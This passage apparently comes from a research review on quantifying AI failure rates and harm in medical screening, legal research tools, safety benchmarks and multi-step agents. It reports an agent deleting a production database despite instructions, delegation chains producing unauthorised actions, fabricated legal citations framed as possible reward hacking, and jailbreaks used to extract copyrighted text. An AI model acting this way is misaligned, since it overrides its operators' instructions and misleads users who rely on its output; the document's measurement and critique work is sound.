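The order in which the doctor and the model answer also matters. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from another trial, in which the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. Letting the model go first keeps its answer independent but exposes the doctor to automation bias. The safest arrangement is for both to commit to an answer before either sees the other's. Amoei and colleagues would send disagreements to a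 second doctor, which takes extra time but doesn't assume that either the first doctor or the model is usually right.

### A trial of the whole arrangement

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that tested radiologists and AI together. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In AI-supported screening, an AI system gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

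The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without. These counts give the following rates.

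| Per 1,000 women screened | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.37 | 4.96 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Total | 7.92 | 6.71 |
| Women without cancer called back for tests | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| Readings by radiologists | 1,155 | 2,075 |

Sensitivity is the first row divided by the third, which gives 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The trial recorded one fewer missed cancer with AI for every 4,700 women. An analyst who had only the sensitivity percentages might instead estimate one fewer for every 2,000. That estimate comes from multiplying the miss rates, 19.5% and 26.2%, by the trial's overall rate of 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, which gives 1.4 missed cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.9 without.

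The shortcut fails because the two groups did not have the same number of known cancers, although random assignment should have given them nearly equal numbers of cancers at the start. Chance may explain part of the gap, but AI-supported screening probably also found cancers that would otherwise have been found after the two years, or never. Each such cancer raises the measured sensitivity without preventing an interval cancer. Finding these cancers may still save lives, since many of the extra ones were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes, though some might never have harmed the patient.

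The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% reduction in interval cancers was not, and the true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction. The result is still reassuring, because radiologists did 44% fewer readings and called back almost the same share of healthy women.

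Testing the AI alone could not have established this. When the AI gave a cancer a low risk score, the scan could lose its second reader, so one error could weaken two checks. The trial's results include that effect, along with any overlap in what radiologists and the AI miss and any change in how radiologists work. The trial also took place in ordinary screening. Strigini and colleagues warn that experiments often include a much higher proportion of cancers than the under 1% found in a screened population, which may change how readers behave.

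The result applies to that arrangement, though, and doesn't show how much the sorting or the markings contributed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, compares that study with two others. In one, an AI system replaced one of two radiologists, and the pair found 4% more cancers. In the other, single radiologists in South Korea found 13.8% more with AI support. The review gives an average across the three but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions.

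Such trials are also slow. This one enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its final results appeared in January 2026. By then a hospital might have wanted to install newer software, and it would have needed a model of the parts, like that of Strigini and colleagues, to judge whether the old result still applied.

### Measuring how much safer a workflow becomes

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that benchmarks should measure the safety an AI system adds to a workflow. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, which tests how well models recognise laboratory hazards. The benchmark's developers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy, partly because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour objects that a system with that score can still catch hazards that a tired or distracted researcher misses.

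In his example, a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI system notices 70%. He multiplies their miss rates, 20% and 30%, and concludes that both would miss 6% of hazards, 14 percentage points fewer than the researcher alone. For an exhausted researcher who notices half of all hazards, adding the AI system reduces the share missed from 50% to 15%.

An imperfect system can make people's work safer, and both the NOHARM trial and the Swedish trial support this. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people with AI did better than people alone in 85% of studies. On average, however, the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. A benchmark that compared the workflow only with unaided people would not show this shortfall.

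Radpour's numbers depend on the researcher and the AI missing hazards independently, and on the researcher acting on every correct warning. He acknowledges that errors can be correlated and that people may ignore warnings or rely on them too much, but his calculations leave these effects out. If the AI still finds 70% of all hazards but only 40% of those the researcher misses, both miss 12%, twice his figure. If the misses are independent but the researcher becomes less watchful, notices only 70% of hazards, and acts on half of the AI's correct warnings about the rest, the pair fails on 19.5% of hazards, almost as many as the researcher missed when working alone.

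He also treats false alarms mainly as a nuisance and missed hazards as the real danger. That is reasonable for a system that only gives warnings, provided people keep heeding them. It is less convincing for the other uses that LabSafety Bench raises concerns about, such as designing experiments, because a wrong instruction can create a new hazard.

A workflow can improve a lot and still not be safe enough. SIL 1, the lowest band in IEC 61508, allows fewer than one failure in ten demands. If each hazard counts as a demand, a researcher who misses 20% of hazards falls short of SIL 1. A pair that misses 12% is safer than the researcher alone but also falls short, while a pair that misses 6% would fall within the band. Anyone benchmarking the workflow therefore has to report its failure rate as well as the improvement.

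## Legal research tools: error rates without a scale of harm

Lawyers and people who can't afford a lawyer use language models to research the law. The models sometimes invent court cases or misstate real ones, which researchers call hallucination. Many studies measure how often this happens, but few grade the harm an error could do, as specialists did for medical advice in NOHARM. The measured rate also depends heavily on what a study counts, and the same system can be wrong in 1.5% of its statements and 20% of its answers.

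### From chatbots to retrieval systems

In a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, general chatbots gave false answers to 58% to 88% of questions about US federal court cases, as Lou and Shin report in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Commercial legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches for relevant legal texts and adds them to the question. Magesh and colleagues tested several of these tools and found that they gave incorrect or unsupported answers for 17% to 33% of queries, according to Williams in *From Process to Evidence* (2026).

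In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (August 2026) tested eight RAG systems, each combining one of two search methods with one of four language models. They asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection law (GDPR) in English and Luxembourg's civil code in French. They split each answer into claims, the smallest statements that someone could check separately, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or didn't support it. The table shows the best and worst system for each source.

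| System and source of law | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with keyword search, GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5 with keyword search, civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3 (8B) with search by meaning, GDPR | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3 (8B) with keyword search, civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |

On the GDPR, GPT-5 with keyword search gave 30 answers with a hallucinated claim, and half of those contained more than one.

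The 8.3% rate for the civil code may be too low. Das and colleagues also give a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims and leaves out those that merely lack support. The stricter rate should never exceed the ordinary one, but for this system it is 16.6% of answers. They don't explain the discrepancy.

They then tried most of the systems on 142 new questions that a legal expert had written. They conclude that the pattern holds beyond the benchmark, which is broadly true of the weak systems. But GPT-5 with keyword search now hallucinated in 33.8% of its civil-code answers, four times its benchmark rate and no better than one of the Llama systems. GPT-4 with search by meaning did best, at 8.5% for the civil code and 4.2% for the GDPR. Someone who had chosen a system by its benchmark score would have chosen badly. (The study includes no commercial products, and its newest model dates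 from August 2025, so current tools may do better.)

### Errors per citation and per filing

The gap between claims and answers comes mostly from length, and it matters even more for court filings. Suppose each citation in a brief has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one wrong citation is

> 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2%

If errors cluster, fewer briefs contain one. At the same 1% error rate per citation, the share of faulty briefs could be as low as 1% if every citation in a faulty brief is wrong, or as high as 20% if no brief has more than one error. To keep faulty briefs below one in 100 with independent errors, the error rate per citation would have to be about 0.05%. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes about 6,000 correct citations in a row.

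Measured rates are far higher. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or the name belonged to a different case. The rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If each brief had 20 citations and errors were independent, 22% of briefs would contain at least one hallucinated citation at the GPT-4o rate, and 74% would at the GPT-5.1 rate.

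The number of citations is also rising. *The New Pro Se* (2026) compares complaints that people without lawyers filed in US federal courts before and after the release of ChatGPT. Complaints that a detector flagged as AI-written had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 3.98 in earlier ones. At those rates, a 5,000-word complaint would contain about 30 citations instead of 20. If each citation has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error rises from 18% to 26%, although the model is no less accurate.

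A rate per citation can also hide large differences between kinds of source. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), a law graduate checked every statute and precedent mentioned in 189 exam answers from three models. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 66.9% were false, compared with 14.8% of 2,575 mentions of statutes. The combined rate is 22% because the models mostly cited statutes. If half the mentions had been precedents, it would have been 41%. A tool tested mainly on statutes could therefore make many more errors in a court where lawyers rely mainly on precedents.

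In the same study, the gap between two models depends on whether false mentions are counted as a share of all mentions or per answer. Without example answers or statutes in the prompt, 34.7% of the mentions by OpenAI's o3 were false, about three times GPT-4o's 11.7%. But o3 also cited far more law, so it made 11 false mentions per answer, about twenty times GPT-4o's rate of roughly one in every two answers. The law professors who graded the answers still preferred o3's, giving them an average of 29.8 points out of 100, against 16.2 for GPT-4o's.

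The fabrication rate also depends on how researchers count citations they can't check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports a rate of 17.87% for legal questions under neutral prompts, counting uncheckable citations as real. Uncheckable citations were almost a hundred times as common in law as in academic subjects. Suppose 18 of 100 citations are found to be fabricated and another 20 can't be checked. The rate is 18% if the 20 count as real, 22.5% if they are left out and 38% if they count as fabricated.

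### Real authorities that don't support the claim

An invented case is comparatively easy to recognise, because a search for it finds nothing. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should count a broader kind of error, which they call a failure of legal warrant. An authority, such as a statute or a court decision, warrants a claim only if it

- exists and supports the claim
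- applies to the jurisdiction and circumstances in question
- is current on the relevant date
- has the legal force that the answer gives it.

In their main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A model can answer yes and cite a real, relevant rule that sets a 30-day deadline. The answer is wrong because another part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

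Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers to each of six such questions to test their grading scheme. None of the 18 answers invented a source, but only seven were adequate. Of the other 11, some overstated a rule and some withheld information that would have been safe to give. They wrote the answers to show these differences, so the result doesn't estimate how often real systems fail.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access and used GPT-5.4 to classify 5,140 citations of statutes and other legal norms. Only 1.6% of the cited norms didn't exist, and another 45.2% were real but didn't support the claim. Counting unsupported claims therefore raises the error rate 29-fold, to 46.8%. Error rates ranged from 9.7% for GPT-5.4 to 76.9% for the worst model, though GPT-5.4's rate may be understated because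 it judged its own answers. Its judgments still seem reliable, since a legal team that checked a sample of answers agreed with it in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation.

This study also compared multiple-choice accuracy with the quality of written answers. The best model got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers. The models ranked almost identically on both measures. A law firm could therefore use the cheaper multiple-choice test to choose a model, but not to estimate how often the model's advice would be wrong.

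Liu and colleagues left unsupported claims out of their rates, so the 6.57% for GPT-5.1 is a minimum. Correcting these errors is also harder than removing invented cases. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested models on Saudi and EU data protection law and found that 40% of the wrong citations on answerable Saudi questions were within three articles of the right one. The models' stated confidence was little help in identifying fabricated citations, averaging 0.91 for those and 0.95 for correct answers.

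### Automated citation checks

Software can catch some of these errors before anyone files a brief. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents use legal databases to find them. An agent using GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but most of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 raised far fewer false alarms but found only 62.8%. If the GPT-5 agent caught the same share of GPT-5.1's invented citations as it did of the planted errors, the rate per citation would fall from 6.57% to about 1%, and nearly one in five 20-citation briefs would still contain at least one invented citation.

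The GPT-5 agent found 83.2% of misrepresented holdings but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because page numbers for many cases are available only in commercial databases. People without a subscription have the same problem when they check citations by hand.

Results are better when the checker is given the right text. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave models the full text of New York court decisions and asked whether each decision supported a given claim. The best model reached 97% accuracy on 3,396 claims, though models still accepted some unsupported ones. They were also worse at detecting missing support than direct contradictions.

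That 97% doesn't directly give the failure rate of a citation checker. Only a quarter of the claims in the benchmark were supported, whereas most claims in a competent lawyer's brief should be. The benchmark also supplies the right court decision, so it doesn't measure mistakes in finding it.

### What a scale of legal harm would contain

Williams, who works for a New York appeals court and the University at Buffalo, finds that existing studies of legal AI measure how often a tool fails, but not how severe its failures are or how likely someone is to catch them in time. A model rule that New York judges may adopt requires anyone who uses AI in a filing to understand the tool's limits and review the result carefully. Nobody has measured how many errors such a review catches. Williams cites a Mississippi case in which a lawyer filed invented material even though the lawyer's firm had a written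 policy of checking AI output.

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a three-level severity scale. Low-risk claims are background statements unlikely to change what the user does. Medium-risk claims may affect how the user plans or prepares documents. High-risk claims concern matters such as deadlines, eligibility, custody, loss of housing, detention, immigration status and steps that can't be undone. Taranukhin and Shwartz leave the numerical weights to legally trained reviewers and haven't yet checked the levels against harm to real users.

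Their proposed score is

> weighted error = total weight of the faulty claims / total weight of all claims

Like NOHARM's weighted score, this weighted error rate is useful for comparing answers but doesn't measure expected harm. Suppose a high-risk claim, such as a deadline, has a weight of 10 and a background statement has a weight of 1. An answer with one wrong deadline and ten correct background statements has an error rate of 10/20, or 50%. Adding a correct high-risk claim lowers the rate to 10/30, or 33%, but the user may still miss the deadline.

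A hazard analysis would also have to connect each kind of error to a harm. The table sketches how one might begin.

| Error | Possible harm | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline later than the true one | A lost claim or appeal | How long the user waits |
| Right or exception left out | A valid claim abandoned, or a home lost | Whether the user gets other advice |
| Invented case in a filing | Sanctions, delay and costs for the other side | Whether someone checks before filing |
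| Real case misdescribed in a filing | A wrong ruling | Whether the opponent or judge reads the case |
| Wrong rule on bail or immigration status | Wrongful detention | Whether a court corrects it, and how soon |

Even errors of the same type can differ in severity. If a tool says the limit for filing an appeal is 30 days when it is actually 60, a user who files early loses nothing, but one who asks on day 40 may give up. If it says 60 days when the limit is 30, the user may miss the deadline and lose the chance to appeal.

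When someone catches an error also matters more than the basic conversion suggests. An invented case does little harm if a lawyer finds it before filing. If the judge finds it afterwards, the court avoids a wrong ruling but may punish the lawyer, and the client may suffer too. An analyst therefore can't count every caught error as harmless.

Suppose 10,000 people a year ask a tool about an appeal deadline, it gives 2% of them a date that is too late, and a tenth of those miss the true deadline as a result. Then 20 people a year lose their chance to appeal. To reduce this to one, the tool could give a late date in at most 0.1% of answers, and a developer would need about 3,000 test questions without such an error to demonstrate that rate. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest starting with 250 prompts, which they estimate would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time. Even if the tool made no such errors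 on 250 questions, the upper confidence bound on its error rate would be 1.2%.

### People without a lawyer

The share of errors that cause harm is probably highest among people who represent themselves. Lou and Shin report that at least one such person was involved in 27% of US federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019, and is involved in about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in state courts each year. Most have no training in checking legal citations and no lawyer to do it for them.

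Benchmarks may underestimate how often a model misleads users. Lou and Shin point out that test questions usually come from legal experts, who have already picked out the relevant facts. A tenant describing a dispute may bury the important fact in a long story or leave it out. When Lou and Shin added typing errors or irrelevant sentences to 100 law exam questions, three small OpenAI models generally became less accurate. They call this a preliminary demonstration, and the models are old, so the results can't show how large the effect is today.

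Das and colleagues also grouped their questions by who was likely to ask them. They report that systems generally hallucinated less on legal experts' questions than on those of civil officers or citizens, with some exceptions. On the civil code, Llama 3 with keyword search hallucinated in 80% of answers to citizens' questions and 26.2% of answers to legal experts' questions. GPT-5 with the same search did better on citizens' questions, hallucinating in 2.9% of answers, compared with 11.7% for legal experts' questions. But these were tidy benchmark questions, so they don't test Lou and Shin's main concern.

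A fair comparison also has to include what happens without the tool. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems. An imperfect tool could therefore have a positive risk balance for them even if it would be unacceptable as a replacement for a lawyer. Researchers would have to compare outcomes for people who use the tool and people who don't to find out.

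### Why court incident counts give no rate

The best-known evidence of harm is Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Williams puts the total at more than 2,293 incidents, though his abstract gives more than 1,500 cases. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

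These lists show that the problem is real and widespread, but not how often it happens, because nobody has counted the filings that lawyers and litigants have made with AI help. The 2,293 incidents would be 2.3% of 100,000 such filings, but 0.023% of ten million. The count of incidents is also incomplete, because an incident enters the database only after someone notices the error and a court writes about it. The database therefore probably overrepresents invented cases relative to real ones that a filing misdescribes.

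The number of affected filings can also rise while the tools improve. Liu and colleagues found that it grew every year, although GPT-5.1 invents citations about a quarter as often as GPT-3.5 did. It may have grown because more people are using AI, each filing contains more citations, or judges are checking more carefully.

A court could measure the rate by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. If 10 of 1,000 filings contained an invented case, the rate would be about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. To get the rate for AI-assisted filings alone, the court would also need to know how many of the filings were AI-assisted. Williams cites a study in which detectors flagged AI-written text in about 18% of federal civil complaints in 2026. If 18% of the sampled filings were AI-assisted and all the invented cases came from AI, about 5.6% of AI-assisted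 filings would contain an invented case.

### Document discovery, where courts accept a measured error rate

This kind of sampling is already established in discovery, the process in which each side in a lawsuit may have to search its files and give the other side the relevant documents. When there are too many files to read, lawyers use software to sort relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Williams reports that courts have accepted this software for over a decade because the parties can estimate its reliability from samples that people have labelled. He cites *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a 2012 decision of a federal court in New York.

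The main measure is the software's recall for relevant documents. Suppose a company has a million documents and the software selects 50,000, of which 40,000 turn out to be relevant. Reviewers then read a random sample of 2,000 from the 950,000 documents it rejected and find 10 relevant ones. That is 0.5% of the sample, which suggests that the software missed about 4,750 relevant documents in all:

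> recall ≈ 40,000 / (40,000 + 4,750) = 89%

The sample is small, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 82% to 95%. The other side can argue that 82% is too low or demand a larger sample, and the judge has a number to consider.

Williams says this works because the set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate, since nobody expects a search to find everything. Computer scientists developed the methods together with lawyers, instead of leaving each firm to test its own software.

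He argues that generative AI has none of these advantages. Every generated document is unique, so in his view the usual statistics don't apply, and a single invented case in a brief is a failure however rarely this happens. He is right about an individual brief, because a low error rate doesn't excuse a lawyer who files a false citation. But a failure-rate target concerns many briefs, and their uniqueness doesn't rule out statistics, since every drive in a self-driving car is unique too. The studies by Liu and Das show that researchers can sample generated citations and claims and estimate how often they are wrong.

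His point about the effort of checking is stronger. A reader can look up a citation in a brief, but can't tell from the brief whether the tool missed an important case. In discovery, reviewers find such omissions by sampling the rejected documents. Legal research has no comparable set to sample, because whether a case matters depends on the argument.

Researchers could instead sample legal questions and have several experts list the authorities that a competent answer to each must include, as doctors did with medical actions for NOHARM. The tool's recall would be the share of those authorities it found. The experts would sometimes disagree about what belongs on a list, and they would have to update it whenever a new decision or statute changed the answer.

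## Refusal tests and agent benchmarks: from scores to harm frequencies

Safety benchmarks also commonly count errors without grading their harm. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them, covering harms such as toxic language, bias and help with crime. Of these, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for instance by citing earlier research or an industry standard. In the other 22, the levels come from the developers' judgement or from a language model, or have no stated basis.

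Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends rather than precise measurements, but the gap is too wide for a few misclassified benchmarks to matter. They also found that 68% of the benchmarks test only single exchanges with a model, so the scores don't reflect harms that develop over a long conversation.

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead someone deciding whether to use a model, in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. For example, developers can run the test as often as they like and tune their model to it. The researchers examined 26 benchmarks and found that each carried a significant risk of misleading users in at least one respect. Their scores for the benchmarks rely on expert judgement, and five reviewers who scored the same benchmark agreed only moderately.

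### Weighting refusals by how common the requests are

A typical safety benchmark sends a model harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. The result helps to compare models, but it doesn't tell an operator how often the model will answer a harmful request in use, because that also depends on how often users make one. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

> calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that are of this kind

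This is a simple use of the operational profile. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real user interactions with chatbots. The table shows the formula applied to Claude 3 Haiku, a March 2024 model used here only to illustrate the method.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Harmful requests answered, per query |
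|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1.15 × 10⁻² |

The model refuses violent and sexual requests at similar rates, but it answers sexual ones almost ten times as often, mostly because users send so many more of them. (A shorter table in the main text of the paper swaps the rows for these two categories. The figures above follow the appendix, where they agree with the formula.)

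In a million queries, the model would answer about 11,500 sexual requests and 11 self-harm requests. An operator might still worry more about the self-harm requests, because the correction leaves out severity.

The correction preserves the ranking of models within a category, where it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. It does not preserve the ranking for the total, although Yu and colleagues write that it leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding up the four categories moves Claude 3 Opus from second place among their 20 models to fifth, and the small version of Llama 3 from seventh to third. This is partly because the overall refusal rate also covers other kinds of request. The rest of the change comes from the weights, since sexual content makes up 86% of the harmful queries in the four categories and Opus refuses fewer sexual requests than the small Llama does.

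The multiplication is valid only if real requests in a category resemble the benchmark's. AIR 2024 contains requests that a model ought to refuse, while real queries with sexual content may include fiction or medical questions that it could reasonably answer. Answering is also not always harmful. Refusing to talk to someone who mentions self-harm may do more damage than replying with care, yet the refusal would improve the model's score.

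They also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. Their own correction shows why the benchmark rate can't be a lower bound on the rate per query. Claude 3 Haiku answers 19.4% of the benchmark's sexual requests, but the sexual requests it answers make up only about 1.2% of all queries. The advice makes more sense within a category, where users may get around refusals in ways the benchmark doesn't include.

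### The same score with fourteen times the exposure

In a newer example, Yu and colleagues estimate the potential harm chatbots cause when American teenagers ask them for mental health advice. They multiply the number of teenagers who do this (5.4 million), an assumed number of conversations a month, each platform's share of users and the prevalence of each problem. They weight the result by severity and by how far the model's replies fall short of a standard for therapists.

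In conversations about suicide attempts that caused an injury, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for gpt-5.6-sol because ChatGPT has 59% of users, compared with 3% for Claude. Per conversation, however, the burden was lower for gpt-5.6-sol, at about 0.34 compared with 0.52 for claude-sonnet-5. A regulator deciding where to look first needs the total burden, while a parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation.

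(The row for Google's gemini-3.6-flash doesn't fit its inputs. A 10% share should give about 7,800 conversations a month, but the paper gives 14,000.)

### An estimate of annual liability

Yu and colleagues also put a price on failures. Their example is a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text after a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. They calculate the cost by multiplying five numbers.

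| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on such jailbreaks | 0.6% | Result for GPT-4 Turbo on the benchmark HarmBench |
| Share of queries that are such jailbreaks | 1% | All jailbreaks in WildChat, whatever they asked for |
| Share of failures that lead to a payment | 0.2% | US copyright lawsuits divided by takedown notices |
| Queries per year | 3.65 million | An assumed 1,000 users a day with ten queries each |
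| Cost per payment | $31,591 | 202 US damages awards, averaged on a logarithmic scale |

The first, second and fourth factors give about 219 failures a year. If 0.2% of those lead to payments, there are 0.44 payments a year, or one every two to three years, and the expected cost is about $14,000 a year. The paper rounds every factor to a power or half-power of ten and gets $10,000.

Only the first factor comes from a safety benchmark. The second is a stand-in, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how many jailbreaks concern copyright. The third assumes that a chatbot's failures lead to lawsuits as often as takedown notices do, although somebody has to see a copy before sending a notice, and a copyright owner will seldom see a private chat. The fourth describes an invented platform. Yu and colleagues say that the calculation illustrates a method and predicts nothing about a real company.

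The paper also uses the wrong average for the cost per payment. It averages awards on a logarithmic scale, which gives a typical award, but an expected cost requires the ordinary mean, which a few huge awards pull up. If the logarithms of the awards follow the bell-shaped curve that the paper uses to describe their spread, the ordinary mean is about $400,000. The expected liability is then about $180,000 a year, 13 times as much as with the paper's average. Correcting the average therefore changes the estimate far more than halving the model's failure rate would.

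### Reliability over many steps

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or changing a database. If it succeeds at each step with probability *p*, the steps are independent and a single error spoils the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is

> Pr(success) = *p*ⁿ

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
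| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore finishes only about 37% of tasks with 100 steps. This fits what METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed of the agents of the time, which often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.)

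The formula underestimates the completion rate if the agent can recover from its errors. Suppose the agent notices and repairs 90% of its errors before they spoil the task. Its effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes 90.5% of the 100-step tasks. If it repairs half of its errors, it completes 61%.

An agent can recover from an error only if it can see the error and still undo it. Agents cope well with visible errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made tools time out or return errors with a probability of 20%, and most models did nearly as well as without the faults. But a wrong assumption doesn't produce an error message, as a broken tool usually does. Some actions also can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to.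 An agent's ability to repair its code is therefore weak evidence of how often it will do something like that.

The formula is also too pessimistic when errors cluster, just as clustering reduces the share of briefs with a wrong citation. A chain of steps fails at the first unrepaired error, so further errors in the same task don't add to the number of failed tasks. With the runway signs and BMW's sensors, clustering had the opposite effect.

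Shared errors also raise the failure rate when one agent checks another, as they do when a doctor checks an AI system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. In the same work, longer chains of delegation in some hierarchies led to more unauthorised actions even while the agents completed more tasks.

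A target also needs a unit. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's exposure in hours of work or in tool calls, and complain that operators rarely record either. Suppose an operator accepts one dangerous action in 10,000 tasks, and each task takes 100 tool calls. To meet that target, the agent can take a dangerous action in at most about one call in a million, unless such actions cluster in a few tasks.

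### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that an agent's average success rate leaves out most of what safety engineers would ask about the agent. They divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same types of action; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
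| Robustness | Success despite tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration (stated confidence matches the success rate); discrimination (higher confidence on successes than on failures); Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the violations |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times, and again with five rewordings of the instructions.

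One measure of outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², calculated for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Two agents with the same 90% success rate can therefore have different consistency scores. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth scores 1 on every task, and it succeeds five times in a row on 90% of tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64, and it succeeds five times in a row on only 59% of tasks.

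Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents often failed on repeated attempts at tasks they had shown they could do, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models still did worse when instructions were reworded. Recent models were clearly better calibrated, but on GAIA they were no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse.

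Newer agents may still fail less often than older ones despite these results, because the metrics are designed to separate reliability from accuracy. An agent that fails every task every time has perfect consistency. If an agent's success rate rises from 50% to 90%, its failures fall by four fifths, even if its reliability score stays the same. Setting a failure-rate target therefore starts with the success rate. The other metrics then help to judge whether that rate will hold under different conditions and whether anyone can predict the failures.

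### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because violations are rare events with potentially extreme consequences, and an average would hide them. Their safety score is

> 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

with severity set at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Suppose an agent does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks. Its safety score is 0.99. If its other three scores are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.95, they average 0.85, and including safety would raise the average to 0.885. The agent's worst property would improve its grade.

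They propose to treat safety as a hard constraint instead, as in aviation and IEC 61508, but they don't set a limit. The safety score is also an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets 0.99 as well, so an operator should look at the rate of severe violations alone.

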